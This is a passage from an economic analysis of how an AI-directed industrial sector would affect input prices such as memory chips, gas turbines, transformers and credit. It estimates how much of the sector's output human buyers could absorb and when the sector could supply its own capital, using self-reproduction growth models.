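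Flash memory, which stores data when the power is off, may go from shortage to glut much sooner. TrendForce expected flash prices to rise by 70 to 75 per cent in the second quarter of 2026. By November it forecast oversupply, with prices flat or slightly down in early 2027 and falling from the second quarter, according to 金融界's *TrendForce预测2027年DRAM产值1.15万亿美元 合约价涨幅逐季放缓* (2026). New flash plants are opening while phone makers are still buying less. A sector can therefore cross the price threshold in a market and later fall back below it if suppliers catch up.

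Higher memory prices also raise costs for the AI companies themselves. TrendForce forecasts that the large cloud companies will raise their capital spending by 98 per cent in 2026 and 50 per cent in 2027, and that memory's share of it will grow from 47 per cent in 2026 to 68 per cent in 2027. If they spent 100 in 2025, they would spend 105 on everything except memory in 2026 and 95 in 2027, so spending on memory would rise by more than total spending in 2027. TrendForce adds that the companies might respond by putting less memory in each AI system, in which case the assumption that the sector never cuts back is too strong.

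### Gas turbines

The supply of gas turbines responds more slowly than the supply of memory. Wood Mackenzie's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis* puts worldwide orders at 110 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2025, while factories can make 60 to 70 GW a year. Wood Mackenzie forecasts that the price will reach $600 per kilowatt by the end of 2027, almost three times the 2019 level. The turbine accounts for 20 to 30 per cent of the cost of an efficient gas plant, and the cost of whole plants has risen too. Latitude Media reports costs of $2,000 per kilowatt or more for plants due in 2030 or 2031, compared with $1,116 to $1,427 for those due sooner.

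Buyers also have to wait longer. GE Vernova, a leading gas turbine manufacturer, had 116 GW of orders and reservations in mid-2026, up from 100 GW a quarter earlier, and was taking reservations for 2031 (Martucci 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). That is almost six years of production at the 20 GW a year the company planned to reach in 2026. Jaffe (2026) puts the backlogs of Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi at 69 and 35 GW. With queues this long, the price rise alone understates the shortage. It also hides lost sales, since a displaced buyer may accept a later delivery date.

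AI's share of turbine demand is less certain than its share of memory demand. GE Vernova's chief executive said that hyperscalers made up about a third of paid reservations, according to a Particle News summary of the company's October 2025 results. That figure covers one manufacturer and leaves out utilities that order turbines because they expect new data centres, but not all of the hyperscalers' computing is for AI. S&P Global's *Data center loads drive gas turbine orders to highest level since 2000* (2026) attributes the surge in American orders mainly to data centres.

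The rule helps to separate AI's effect on the price from that of other demand. *Global gas turbine demand enters new growth cycle* (Luckow 2026) puts American orders for large turbines at 51 GW in 2025, after a 20-year average below 10 GW. The extra orders, about 41 GW, equal about 63 per cent of world manufacturing capacity. With elasticities of 0.2 and 0.3, this added demand would multiply the price by 3.8. If AI accounted for only a third of it, AI alone would have raised the price by about 54 per cent. The projected price, at three times the 2019 level, lies between these results, but it includes eight years of general inflation, and some of the extra orders must have gone to factories with spare capacity.

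AI accounts for only part of the rise in turbine prices. Luckow describes growing demand from Asia and the Middle East, and from power systems that need backup for wind and solar. Wood Mackenzie lists shortages of skilled labour, too few suppliers of the most heat-resistant turbine blades, and trade-related costs, which would include tariffs. Utility Dive adds restricted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. These factors would raise turbine prices even if no one built another data centre.

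Manufacturers are expanding capacity by much less than orders have grown. GE Vernova is increasing production from about 50 large turbines a year to between 70 and 80 by late 2026, and Mitsubishi plans to double its capacity by 2028. Luckow expects manufacturers' plans to add roughly 30 per cent to the industry's capacity by 2030. A 30 per cent increase in capacity after a near-tripling of the price implies a supply elasticity of about 0.24, even with several years to respond. The short-run assumption of 0.2 is therefore also reasonable for turbines in the medium run.

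Caution plausibly explains manufacturers' limited expansion. In October 2025, according to Utility Dive, GE Vernova saw no justification for expanding beyond 20 GW a year, although it had sold most of its production slots through 2028. Orders had last been this high around 2000, and American demand was then much weaker for two decades. But according to S&P Global, Siemens Energy has since raised its forecast of worldwide installations from 90–100 GW a year to 110–120. That exceeds Wood Mackenzie's capacity figure even with 30 per cent added, so Siemens Energy and Wood Mackenzie are probably counting different ranges of turbines.

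### Transformers

Shortages in the power industry can have causes other than AI. American prices for grid transformers, which change the voltage of electricity, rose steeply in 2021 and 2022, before the AI buildout was large, as supply chains broke down and steel became more expensive. An estimate of AI's effect that compares today's price with the 2019 price would wrongly include that earlier rise.

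GE Vernova's accounts give a rough upper limit on the share of its electrical equipment that AI companies order directly. Its backlog of electrification equipment, which includes transformers and switchgear, grew by $6.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to about $26 billion, according to tED magazine's *GE Vernova Reports 3Q 2025 Financial Results*. Hyperscalers ordered roughly $900 million of electrical equipment from the company in that period, Particle News reported. Backlog growth is roughly new orders minus deliveries, so total orders must have been well above $6.5 billion and the hyperscalers' share of them below 14 per cent. The hyperscalers' figure excludes the many more transformers that utilities buy to connect data centres.

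Extra transformer supply is on a similar schedule to extra memory supply. Prolec, a transformer maker that GE Vernova agreed to buy outright in 2025, had put about $300 million into expanding its American and Mexican plants. According to the summary in StatementDog's *GE Vernova Inc (GEV) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, that spending peaks in 2026 to support sales in 2028, and Prolec has no obvious capacity bottleneck. The acquisition cost more than $5 billion but added no capacity, because it only changed who owned half of an existing company, so counting takeovers as new supply would badly overstate the supply response.

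### Finance

Money is an input too, and its price is the interest rate. AI companies long paid for their investment out of profits, but investment has outgrown profits. Borrowing can then rise much faster than investment. A company that invests 100 and makes a profit of 80 borrows 20. If its investment doubles while its profit rises to 100, it borrows 100, five times as much.

According to July 2026 figures from Aldasoro and colleagues, AI firms raised $243 billion from bonds in 2025, up from $79 billion in 2023. Their share of all bonds issued by non-financial companies rose from about four to eight per cent. Other companies' bond issuance still rose over the same period, from about $2.0 trillion to $2.8 trillion. Phone makers, by contrast, cut their output sharply when AI companies competed with them for memory chips.

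Private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks, comes closest to an input whose price AI demand has barely moved. Loans to AI-related companies grew from almost nothing to more than $200 billion, nearly eight per cent of the market. In a January 2026 study, Aldasoro and colleagues found that these companies paid 6.2 percentage points above the benchmark interest rate and other borrowers paid 6.1, an insignificant difference after allowing for the terms of the loans and the type of borrower. This shows that lenders do not charge AI companies extra, but not whether AI demand has made private credit more expensive for everyone. If it had, both groups would be paying more and the difference between them would still be small.

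One can estimate the effect on interest rates in general by replacing the elasticities with the percentage changes in saving and borrowing per percentage-point rise in the interest rate. If, for illustration, a one-point rise led savers to provide 1% more funds and other borrowers to invest 5% less, then added demand of 3% of world investment, about the size of the 2026 buildout, would raise interest rates by half a point. Neither of the two studies estimates this effect, and half a point would be hard to distinguish from the influence of central banks and government borrowing.

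Evidence of displaced investment is mixed. Aldasoro and colleagues found that countries better prepared for AI had higher business investment and higher total investment, which suggests that the extra business investment had not displaced housing and public projects. *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (Estevao 2026) describes American construction, manufacturing and other industries sensitive to interest rates as lagging behind the AI-intensive ones. AI borrowing may have caused the lag by raising their costs, but tariffs or tight monetary policy could also explain it.

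### What share of a market is too large

AI's share was between a fifth and a half in the DRAM market, where prices rose sixfold, and about eight per cent in the credit markets where no effect is visible. The threshold depends on how quickly supply can grow, so these figures do not place it between eight and twenty per cent for every market. Lenders can move money from other assets within days, while a memory maker needs years to add a plant, so eight per cent of the DRAM market would have had a much larger effect than eight per cent of private credit.

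The rule gives a threshold for each kind of market when turned around. What matters is the demand that suppliers had no time to build for, so the threshold also depends on how much of the sector's purchasing is recent:

threshold share = tolerated price rise × combined short-run elasticity ÷ fraction of the sector's purchases added within the suppliers' building time

If the sector doubles yearly and plants take three years to build, seven-eighths of its purchases are that recent. At South Korea's growth rate of 8.6 per cent a year, the fraction would be 22 per cent. For a tolerated price rise of ten per cent, the approximate thresholds, as shares of the original market, are:

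| Combined short-run elasticity | Sector doubling every year | Sector growing 8.6% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25, as the phone figures suggest for DRAM | 3% | 11% |
| 0.5, as in the worked example | 6% | 23% |
| 2, an input that is easy to expand or replace | 23% | 91% |

South Korea's share of a market could thus be about four times as large as that of a sector doubling every year before it had the same effect on the price. South Korea was a price-taker because it grew more slowly, as well as because it was small. An AI-directed sector would stop being a price-taker at a smaller size than the East Asian record suggests, even if it bought the same goods.

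The AI buildout passed the price threshold in DRAM while total AI investment was still under one per cent of world output, so a sector can raise prices in the tightest markets years before it is large overall. The buildout has not passed the threshold in every market. Aldasoro and colleagues found that American export prices for goods with little AI content stayed flat or fell while prices of AI-related goods climbed. A sector building factories and mines would also need more machine tools and steel than today's data centres do, and relatively less memory, so its tightest markets may differ from today's.

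## Estimating how much of the sector's output the human economy can buy

An AI-directed sector that cannot yet make its own inputs has to pay someone else for them, either from sales or with money from lenders and investors. Its yearly budget is

purchases from the outside economy = sales revenue + outside finance

Sales revenue includes only what customers outside the sector pay. When an AI-run steel mill sells to an AI-run robot factory, the sector as a whole gains no money to spend elsewhere. Outside finance includes loans, proceeds from new shares, and profits that an owner brings in from another business, as when Google pays for data centres out of its advertising income. Purchases include wages, interest and dividends as well as turbines and copper.

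How much the sector can buy with this money depends on prices. Suppose it sells 100 units at $1 each, raises $50 of finance and buys 150 units of inputs at $1 each. It then doubles its sales to 200 units, which lowers its output price by 40 per cent, while its own purchases raise input prices by 20 per cent. Revenue rises only from $100 to $120. With another $50 of finance the sector has $170, which buys about 142 units of inputs, fewer than the 150 it bought before doubling its sales.

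An estimate takes four steps.

1. Measure the sector's sales to outside customers.
2. Choose an elasticity of demand for the whole range of products it will sell.
3. Work out the price and the revenue at the larger volume.
4. Add the finance that lenders and investors are likely to provide, and divide by expected input prices.

### Revenue when sales double

If demand has a constant elasticity ε, selling q times as much multiplies the price by q^(−1/ε) and revenue by q^(1 − 1/ε).

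| Elasticity of demand | Price after sales double | Revenue after sales double | Revenue after five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 times | 0.5 times | 0.03 times |
| 1 | 0.5 times | unchanged | unchanged |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 1.41 times | 5.7 times |

As the sector sells more, its revenue falls if the price elasticity of demand is below one, stays level if it is exactly one, and rises if it is above one. But even at an elasticity of 2, a sector that doubled the quantity it sold every year would double its revenue only every two years, so it could not keep doubling its purchases yearly without more and more outside finance.

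A single owner facing an elasticity below one would earn more by selling less. Competing firms can't do this, because each gains customers by undercutting the others. AI services already face this kind of competition. Fortune (2026) reported in June that companies were turning to cheaper open-source Chinese models, and that Microsoft was considering one for its own AI agent.

### Acemoglu and Ventura's model of falling export prices

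Because the sector would sell many products, the elasticity of a whole economy's exports is a better guide than that of a single good. *The World Income Distribution* (Acemoglu and Ventura, 2002) estimates such an elasticity and builds a growth model around it. In this model, unlike Ventura's 1997 model, different countries' exports are not interchangeable.

1. In each country, one unit of capital always makes one unit of output. There are no diminishing returns at home, and a country closed to trade could grow at the same rate for ever.
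2. Each country makes its own set of goods, which foreign buyers treat as imperfect substitutes for other countries' goods.
3. New capital takes some domestic capital and some goods from the rest of the world to build.
4. A country that accumulates faster than the world has more of the same goods to sell, so their price falls. Each machine then earns less, and its earnings buy fewer of the foreign goods that go into the next machine.

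The country's return on capital falls until its economy grows no faster than the world's, although it stays richer than it would have been. Meanwhile, its purchases raise the prices of other countries' exports, which raises the return on capital in those countries.

Two formulas summarise the model, with everything measured relative to its starting value:

export price = (number of goods the country makes ÷ its income relative to the world)^(1/(ε − 1))

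return on capital = (export price)^τ

Here τ is the share of traded goods in the cost of new capital. With Acemoglu and Ventura's elasticity of 2.6, export prices fall by 35 per cent when a country's income doubles relative to the world's, so the doubling requires about three times as much output. The return on capital falls by less than the export price if the country makes part of its equipment from its own resources.

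| Share of traded goods in new capital (τ) | Fall in return after relative income doubles | Fall after five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 35% | 89% |
| 30%, Acemoglu and Ventura's value | 12% | 48% |
| 5% | 2% | 10% |

A young AI-directed sector would be near the top row, because it would buy most of its equipment from outside. If it learned to make its own, it would move down the table, and falling export prices would matter less. The last column applies only to a sector that is still small after five doublings, since the model treats every country as a negligible part of the world.

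#### Where the estimate comes from

Acemoglu and Ventura find no simple relationship between growth and changes in the terms of trade across 79 countries between 1965 and 1985. They argue that the simple comparison mixes two kinds of growth. A country that grows by accumulating capital sells more of its existing goods and has to accept lower prices, while one that grows by developing better products can charge more. These effects could cancel out across many countries.

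To isolate growth from capital accumulation, Acemoglu and Ventura first predict each country's growth from its income in 1965, holding schooling and life expectancy constant. Countries that were poor for their level of schooling and health had more capital still to accumulate, so they tended to grow faster. The terms of trade fall by 0.6 points for each extra point of this predicted growth, which implies the elasticity of 2.6. The working paper's estimate was 0.7 points, which implies an elasticity of 2.4.

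The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error of 0.27 gives a 95 per cent range of roughly 0.1 to 1.1 points, which corresponds to elasticities from 14 down to 1.9. If output doubled, prices would fall by 5 per cent with an elasticity of 14 and by 31 per cent with an elasticity of 1.9. Excluding five oil exporters hardly changes the estimate, but it is then no longer significant at the 5 per cent level. The countries that were poor in 1965 also sold different goods from the rich ones, and if the prices of those goods fell for unrelated reasons, the method would wrongly attribute the fall to growth.

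Buyers in the sample had twenty years to adjust to economies that grew by a few per cent a year. Buyers would have much less time to find uses for the output of an AI-directed sector that doubled yearly, so its prices would probably fall further than an elasticity of 2.6 implies. The model also assumes that the elasticity exceeds one, which rules out cases where a country becomes poorer by producing more, so it cannot be used to show that the sector would avoid falling revenue.

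#### New products

The number of goods is in the numerator of the first formula, so a country's export prices would not fall if its range of goods grew as fast as its income. If its relative income doubled while its range grew by half, prices would fall by 16 per cent, compared with 35 per cent if the range had not grown.

Acemoglu and Ventura explain why ordinary countries do not escape this way. In an extended version of their model, each new good needs a worker to run its production. Wages rise in step with national income, so adding a good always costs the same fraction of that income, and the number of goods settles at a fixed level. They note in a footnote that if this cost rose more slowly than wages, the number of goods would keep growing and prices would fall more slowly, but world growth would accelerate without limit. They assume that the cost rises in step with wages to keep growth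 steady.

The footnote's case may be more realistic for an AI-directed sector, because AI systems could design new products and run their production without scarce human workers. But the new products would still have to attract additional spending. A cheaper robot that replaces last year's model would be sold to the same customers with the same budgets.

### AI revenue and AI investment in late 2026

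The current AI buildout shows how the budget works when purchases far exceed sales. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on capital in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier.

AI revenue is harder to measure than investment, partly because companies often report a run rate, which scales up recent sales to a full year. Anthropic reported a run rate of $81 billion in a filing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026*, 2026). Its actual third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, equivalent to $67 billion a year (Dina, *Anthropic tells investors Q3 revenue reached $16.8bn, FT reports*, 2026). The run rate accurately predicts the coming year's revenue only if sales stay at the October level. They could keep rising, but Anthropic warns in the filing that growth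 may slow sharply (Ehsan, *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*, 2026).

Sales through partners cause another discrepancy. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue was approaching $50 billion, although the press had reported $68 billion in August. The higher figure included gross revenue from OpenAI's partners, to make it comparable with Anthropic's, according to *AI stocks crumble on report that OpenAI's annualized revenue is much lower* (Wheatley, 2026). Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use an OpenAI model, and the cloud company passes on $20. OpenAI's net revenue is $20, but the customer has spent $100 on AI. The gross figure is better for the budget, as long as the same $100 is not also counted in the total as cloud revenue.

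| Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 | Amount | Compared with $210 billion of capital spending |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, gross | about $34 billion | 16% |
| All cloud infrastructure services | $168 billion | 80% |

The cloud figure comes from Haranas (2026), in *AWS Vs. Microsoft Azure Vs. Google Cloud Q3 Earnings Face-Off*, and includes a lot of revenue from ordinary computing. The two developers' figure excludes other companies' AI sales. AI revenue probably lies between the two, and some of it has to pay for electricity and staff before any can go to new equipment.

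Other estimates also find a large gap. *The AI buildout enters the show-me-the-money phase* (Peck, 2026) reports that two Stanford economists put the difference between six companies' spending and their AI revenue since 2024 at nearly $1 trillion. Goldman Sachs found that AI revenue was still too low to cover the investment, though it is more optimistic about eventual returns. Peck also reports that, on the Stanford economists' figures, AI revenue would have to triple or quadruple every year for a decade, starting next year. Ten triplings would multiply revenue by 59,000, turning even $10 billion into several times world output. The economists presumably mean that revenue must be three or four times its present level in each of those years.

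Older businesses have so far covered much of the gap, but they have little cash left to contribute. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash that remains after capital spending, fell to $62 billion in the year to September from $209 billion a year earlier. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion (Chittum 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*).

As AI companies borrow more and sign long-term contracts, lenders and suppliers gain a claim on future sales. Anthropic has committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, of which $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. That averages about $108 billion a year, a third more than its October run rate.

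Demand for AI seems strong despite the gap. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was more than three times its revenue for all of 2025, Google's cloud revenue more than doubled in a year, and Microsoft reported that demand still exceeded supply. This growth does not establish that the elasticity is above one, even though Binder notes that the price of a given level of AI capability falls rapidly every year. The models also improved, which would raise revenue at any elasticity. Acemoglu and Ventura's simple comparison went wrong for the same reason.

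### Whether human demand runs out

One view is that a sector serving human customers would soon stop expanding. A household with two cars will pay little for a third, and producers have no reason to build one if the materials are worth more in another use. Cheaper production delays the end of growth, and how long depends on the price elasticity of demand. If automation cut the price of manufactured goods by three-quarters, people would buy twice as many at an elasticity of 0.5, four times as many at 1 and 16 times as many at 2. An industry that doubled its output every year would reach those limits in one, two and four years respectively, and would then need another large fall in costs to sell more.

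Binder argues that unmet wants are much larger than this suggests. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Cheap production would also create demand for things that few people can now afford, such as custom-built mansions and round-the-clock personal care. On Binder's figure, a sector that starts at one per cent of the size of the outside economy would overtake it after about seven doublings but would need about ten to satisfy those wants.

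The first argument is strongest for a single product, and most fast-growing industries have filled their markets and slowed. Binder's figure instead covers all physical goods, including many that their eventual users do not buy today. However, it measures what people would like to have, while the sector's budget depends on what they can pay.

The outside economy can pay only with what it produces or owns. If outsiders spent a fifth of their income on the sector's products, its sales would equal a fifth of outside output. Revenue that started at one per cent of outside output would reach that level after 4.3 doublings, even if many people still lacked good housing. Automation might also lower the wages most people would use to buy these products. Governments could tax the sector and give the money to people who would spend it on the sector's products. That would raise living standards, but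 the sector would only get its own money back, so it could not buy any more turbines than before.

Besides consumer goods, the sector could sell equipment to businesses, such as robots that replace workers or old machines in ordinary factories. This market is large, because world investment is about a quarter of world output, but it is still part of the outside economy's spending, so the same limit applies.

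Reinvestment within the sector needs no outside buyer. The fastest-growing economy in Binder's calculations makes mainly machinery, materials, energy and factories for its own use, so consumer demand doesn't affect the self-reproduction rate. In Binder's slower case, where the sector reinvests only half its output, the flow of goods to people would grow as fast as the sector. If people did not want that much, the owners could reinvest more. But they can reinvest only output that is useful inside the sector, and a company can't turn unsold AI subscriptions into materials such as copper.

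A sceptic can reply that investors would stop building factories early if they expected demand for the output to run out. Binder answers that countries and companies would keep reinvesting to stay competitive with one another. In an economy that doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production, which can be used to make weapons. Military demand is harder to satisfy than demand for cars because each government compares its arsenal with its rivals'. But until governments can tax the sector itself on a large scale, they have to pay for military orders with taxes and loans from the outside economy.

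## Calculating when the sector can supply itself

An AI-directed sector depends on sales and outside finance only while it has to buy most of its equipment. Estimating when that ends takes four steps.

1. Choose a self-reproduction rate (g) that fits the sector's energy source, its operating hours and the fraction of its output that it reinvests.
2. Estimate what share of the outside economy's yearly output investors will put into the sector. Divide it by the expected rise in input prices to get the outside investment share (s).
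3. Calculate the date and size at which the sector's own additions to its capital overtake what it receives from outside.
4. Check for inputs that the sector will still be unable to make at that date.

### What the self-reproduction rate measures

An example is an economy with only two industries, steel and machines. It makes $100 of machines a year, which takes $50 of steel. Each dollar of yearly machine output requires $1 of installed machines, and each dollar of yearly steel output requires $2, so $200 of machines are at work. A tenth of them wear out every year. Of the $100 of new machines, $20 replace the worn-out ones and $80 are additions. Capital therefore grows at a rate g of 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4 a year. The doubling time is ln 2 ÷ g, or 0.69 ÷ 0.4, which is 1.7 years.

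If both industries ran their plants for twice as many hours, they would need only $100 of machines for the same output. If a tenth of these still wore out each year, g would rise to 0.9. At the original hours, g would fall from 0.4 to 0.2 if people consumed half of the additions. It also depends on how the machines are divided between the industries, since an economy with all its machines in steel mills could not make new ones.

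Binder (2026), in Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, does this calculation for 398 US industries.

1. The input-output tables give the goods and services that each industry uses up per dollar of output.
2. Other official data give the equipment and buildings each industry needs. Binder adds the roads, water systems and public power plants that industry relies on, which brings the total to about $34 trillion.
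3. Equipment typically loses 10 to 20 per cent of its value a year, and structures 2 to 4 per cent. Each industry has to replace these losses before it can grow.
4. Robots and data centres take the place of workers. A robot body costs $30,000, and $425,000 of data-centre capital replaces about 130 workers. Each industry needs these in proportion to its current spending on labour.
5. With consumption and exports set to zero, Binder finds the mix of industries that can grow fastest with every industry growing at the same rate.

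In symbols, the last step solves

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

where x lists the output of each industry, A holds the inputs used up per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out capital, and B the capital required. Only one value of g allows every industry to have a positive output, and that value is the self-reproduction rate.

| What the calculation includes | Plants run as they do today | Plants run round the clock, with normal downtime | Plants never stop |
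|---|---|---|---|
| Free robots and computing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing at cost | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Costlier mining and energy as well | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Construction delays as well | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |

At a growth rate of 0.56, the sector doubles in 1.2 years, at 0.79 in ten and a half months, and at 0.59 in 14 months. The last row assumes average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. Delays matter more in a fast-growing economy because materials in an unfinished factory produce nothing while the rest of the economy grows.

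### Choosing a value

The 0.59 figure is a reasonable starting point for a sector that uses today's methods and runs its machines around the clock. Several assumptions could lower it. The round-the-clock rate of 0.79 would fall to 0.46 if robots cost ten times as much and AI needed ten times as much computing. It would fall to 0.50 if nuclear power replaced fossil fuels, and to 0.45 if solar panels with four hours of battery storage replaced them. A reader commented on *The AI Industrial Explosion* that four hours of storage is far too little for a reliable supply. Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too high for current technology.

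Energy provides a separate check on g. Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* starts from the energy payback time, which is how long a power system takes to produce the energy needed to build another one. An economy that depends on that system cannot grow faster than one divided by the payback time, even if nothing else limits its growth. For an economy running on today's solar panels, the payback time is about 1.6 years, so g cannot exceed about 0.64.

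The choice of country matters less. With free labour and coarser data, Binder's method gives rates of 0.39 for Germany, 0.54 for the United States and 0.68 for France. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there, because Chinese production uses more labour and less capital.

Better production methods could raise the rate considerably. Today's factories economise on labour, which would be cheap in an automated economy, and use a lot of capital, which would be scarce. Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates what happens if AI removes offices and other facilities that only human workers need, manages every plant well, builds cheaper machines that wear out sooner, and revives older methods that used more workers and less machinery. With these changes, Binder's central estimate of the rate is between 1 and 2 a year. Removing offices is the best-supported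 change. The gain from cheaper machines is much less certain, because it depends on how far engineers could simplify each kind of equipment.

Construction delays limit these gains. In a one-industry economy where a dollar of capital makes c dollars of new capital a year, and each new piece takes L years to start working, the growth rate solves

g = c × e^(−gL)

With c = 0.79 and a delay of half a year, g is 0.59. Doubling c to 1.58 raises g only to 0.97. A realistic figure for delays therefore matters even more when an estimate uses a high value of g.

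All these rates describe a possible economy, and nothing close to it exists. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years, according to Forethought.

### A sector that outsiders help to build

Binder's simple growth model, which the self-supply threshold comes from, has two parts: reinvestment and outside supply. If K is the value of the sector's capital and Y is the yearly output of the outside economy, then

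yearly increase in K = gK + sY

A sector that starts with nothing and receives a constant inflow has, after t years,

K(t) = (sY ÷ g) × (e^(gt) − 1)

Binder counts total output as having doubled when the sector's capital reaches kY, where k is the capital-output ratio of the whole economy. This happens at

t = (1 ÷ g) × ln(1 + gk ÷ s)

About 13 per cent of US output goes into structures, equipment and housing. Binder treats this as a rough upper limit on s, because the rest of the economy mostly makes consumer goods and services that a sector of factories could not use. At that limit, total output doubles in about five years. If investors contribute only 0.1 per cent of output, it takes about twelve years. The examples below use g = 0.6 and k = 3, which give similar doubling times of 4.5 and 12.5 years.

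The table follows the sector at s = 13 per cent, with the outside economy's yearly output set at 100.

| Years | Sector's capital | Added yearly from its own output | Added yearly from outside | Growth rate of its capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 11 | 13 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 50 | 30 | 13 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 109 | 66 | 13 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 217 | 130 | 13 | 0.66 |

The sector grows faster than g at first because the outside supply is large compared with what the sector already has. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes the same effect for robots. In its example, a robot earns back twice its cost every year, so investors rush to fund more, and the number of robots can grow faster than their earnings alone would allow until the market is saturated. Growth funded only by the robots' earnings is therefore a "soft lower bound" on actual growth.

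A robot's payback time does not measure the self-reproduction rate. A robot that pays for itself in six months earns enough to buy another from an existing supplier, but a sector that supplies itself must also build the mines, power plants and machine tools needed to produce the second robot. The robot's earnings, and therefore its payback time, depend on human wages, which might fall once robots are plentiful.

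### When reinvestment overtakes outside supply

Binder does not calculate the self-supply threshold, but it follows from the same equation. The sector's own additions equal the outside supply when gK = sY, so

K ÷ Y = s ÷ g

Putting this into the formula for K(t) gives e^(gt) = 2, and therefore

t = ln 2 ÷ g

With g = 0.6, the sector crosses the threshold after about 1.2 years. This date does not depend on s, because doubling the outside supply also doubles the capital the sector has built up by any given date. Its reinvestment therefore doubles too, and the ratio of reinvestment to outside supply stays the same.

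The size at which the sector can supply itself does depend on s. If we calculate the sector's output by dividing its capital by k, as Binder does, its output at that point is s ÷ (gk) times the outside economy's.

| Outside investment share (s) | Years to the self-supply threshold | Sector's size at the threshold, using k = 3 | Years until its capital matches the outside economy's |
|---|---|---|---|
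| 13% | 1.2 | 7% | 4.5 |
| 1% | 1.2 | 0.6% | 8.7 |
| 0.1% | 1.2 | 0.06% | 12.5 |

The share of the world economy at which a sector passes this threshold depends on how much investors support it. A heavily supported sector could be 5 per cent of the size of the outside economy and still depend mainly on investors, while one with modest support could pass the threshold when still too small to show up in economic statistics. The middle row is closest to today's total AI spending, but very little of that spending goes to factories that could build more factories, so the matching s today is far below one per cent.

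The sizes in the table rely on k = 3, an average that includes houses, shops and offices. At that average, a dollar of capital produces 33 cents of output a year, but a sector with g = 0.6 reinvests 60 cents a year for every dollar of capital, so it must produce at least that much. If we use the sector's own productivity, its output at the threshold is s times the outside economy's, or 13 per cent in the first row rather than 7, and it matches the outside economy's after 3.6 years instead of 4.5. The 7 per cent figure is safest to read as a comparison of capital stocks.

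When the sector passes the threshold, at 1.2 years, 69 per cent of all the capital it has added has come from outside. Its own contribution reaches half only after 2.1 years. Outside support would matter much less after the threshold, though. If investors withdrew completely at that point, the sector's capital would match the outside economy's after 5.5 years, one year later than with their continued help, provided that the sector could make everything it needed.

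The time to the threshold is measured from when the first outside-funded equipment begins working. Most factories today take one to two years to build, so the threshold would come two or three years after investors started spending.

#### Sensitivity to the two rates

At s = 13 per cent, different values of g give these results:

| Case | g | Years to the self-supply threshold | Sector's size then, using k = 3 | Years until its capital matches |
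|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round-the-clock plants after delays, about half of output reinvested | 0.32 | 2.2 | 14% | 6.6 |
| Solar power with short storage, before delays | 0.45 | 1.5 | 10% | 5.4 |
| Round-the-clock plants after delays | 0.59 | 1.2 | 7% | 4.5 |
| The same plants before mining costs and delays | 0.79 | 0.9 | 5% | 3.7 |
| Middle of Binder's range for better methods | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3% | 2.4 |

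Outside investment is also unlikely to stay constant. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models an economy in which saving comes from the income of capital and "artificial labour". As machines take over more tasks, saving shifts towards the automated system, so more money is available to expand it. Suppose s starts at 1 per cent, doubles every year, and stops rising at 13 per cent. The sector's capital would then match the outside economy's after 6.4 years, compared with 8.7 if s stayed at 1 per cent. The sector would take longer than 1.2 years to reach the self-supply threshold, because the outside supply would keep growing in the meantime.

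### What higher input prices do to the dates

The model has no prices. It treats s as a physical quantity of equipment, but investors supply money. If inputs cost three times as much, 13 per cent of outside output buys what 4.3 per cent used to buy. The sector's capital then matches the outside economy's after 6.25 years instead of 4.5.

| Input prices compared with the start | Effective s | Years until the sector's capital matches |
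|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13% | 4.5 |
| 1.5 times | 8.7% | 5.1 |
| 2 times | 6.5% | 5.6 |
| 3 times | 4.3% | 6.25 |
| 6 times | 2.2% | 7.4 |

As a rule of thumb, multiplying prices by p delays the date by a little less than ln(p) ÷ g years. The delay is limited because higher prices affect only the sector's purchases, and most of its later growth comes from its own production.

The relevant price is the average for everything the sector buys. The price of DRAM rose almost sixfold. If an input whose price rose sixfold had made up a tenth of the sector's original spending, and other prices had not changed, the same purchases would have cost 1.5 times as much, which corresponds to a delay of about seven months. Applying the sixfold rise to all of s would give a delay of almost three years.

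High input prices delay the match most when they come early in the buildout. If prices triple for the first two years and then return to normal, the match comes after 5.5 years, one year later than it would at normal prices. If prices are normal for two years and triple afterwards, the delay is under four months. Binder expects a tight market for machinery at the start of a boom, which would therefore delay the match more than the same shortage later.

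Higher prices don't change the date of the self-supply threshold, which stays at 1.2 years, because a sector that buys less outside equipment also has less capital to reinvest from. But the sector is only a third as large when it reaches the threshold, with capital equal to 2.4 per cent of the outside economy's instead of 7 per cent. A low share at the threshold can therefore mean that the sector has trouble buying equipment rather than that it is good at making its own.

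A very large s also raises prices, which in turn reduces s. Suppose the sector wants half of the equipment and structures that the outside economy now produces, or 6.5 per cent of outside output at the original prices. With the elasticities assumed earlier for an input in short supply, prices rise to 2.8 times their original level, so the purchase costs 18 per cent of outside output. Buying a quantity equal to the full 13 per cent would cost more than the outside economy's entire output. Supply would respond more over several years, and some of these goods are easy to make, but 13 per cent is still too high for a central estimate of what a sector could obtain in its first year.

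### Inputs the sector cannot make

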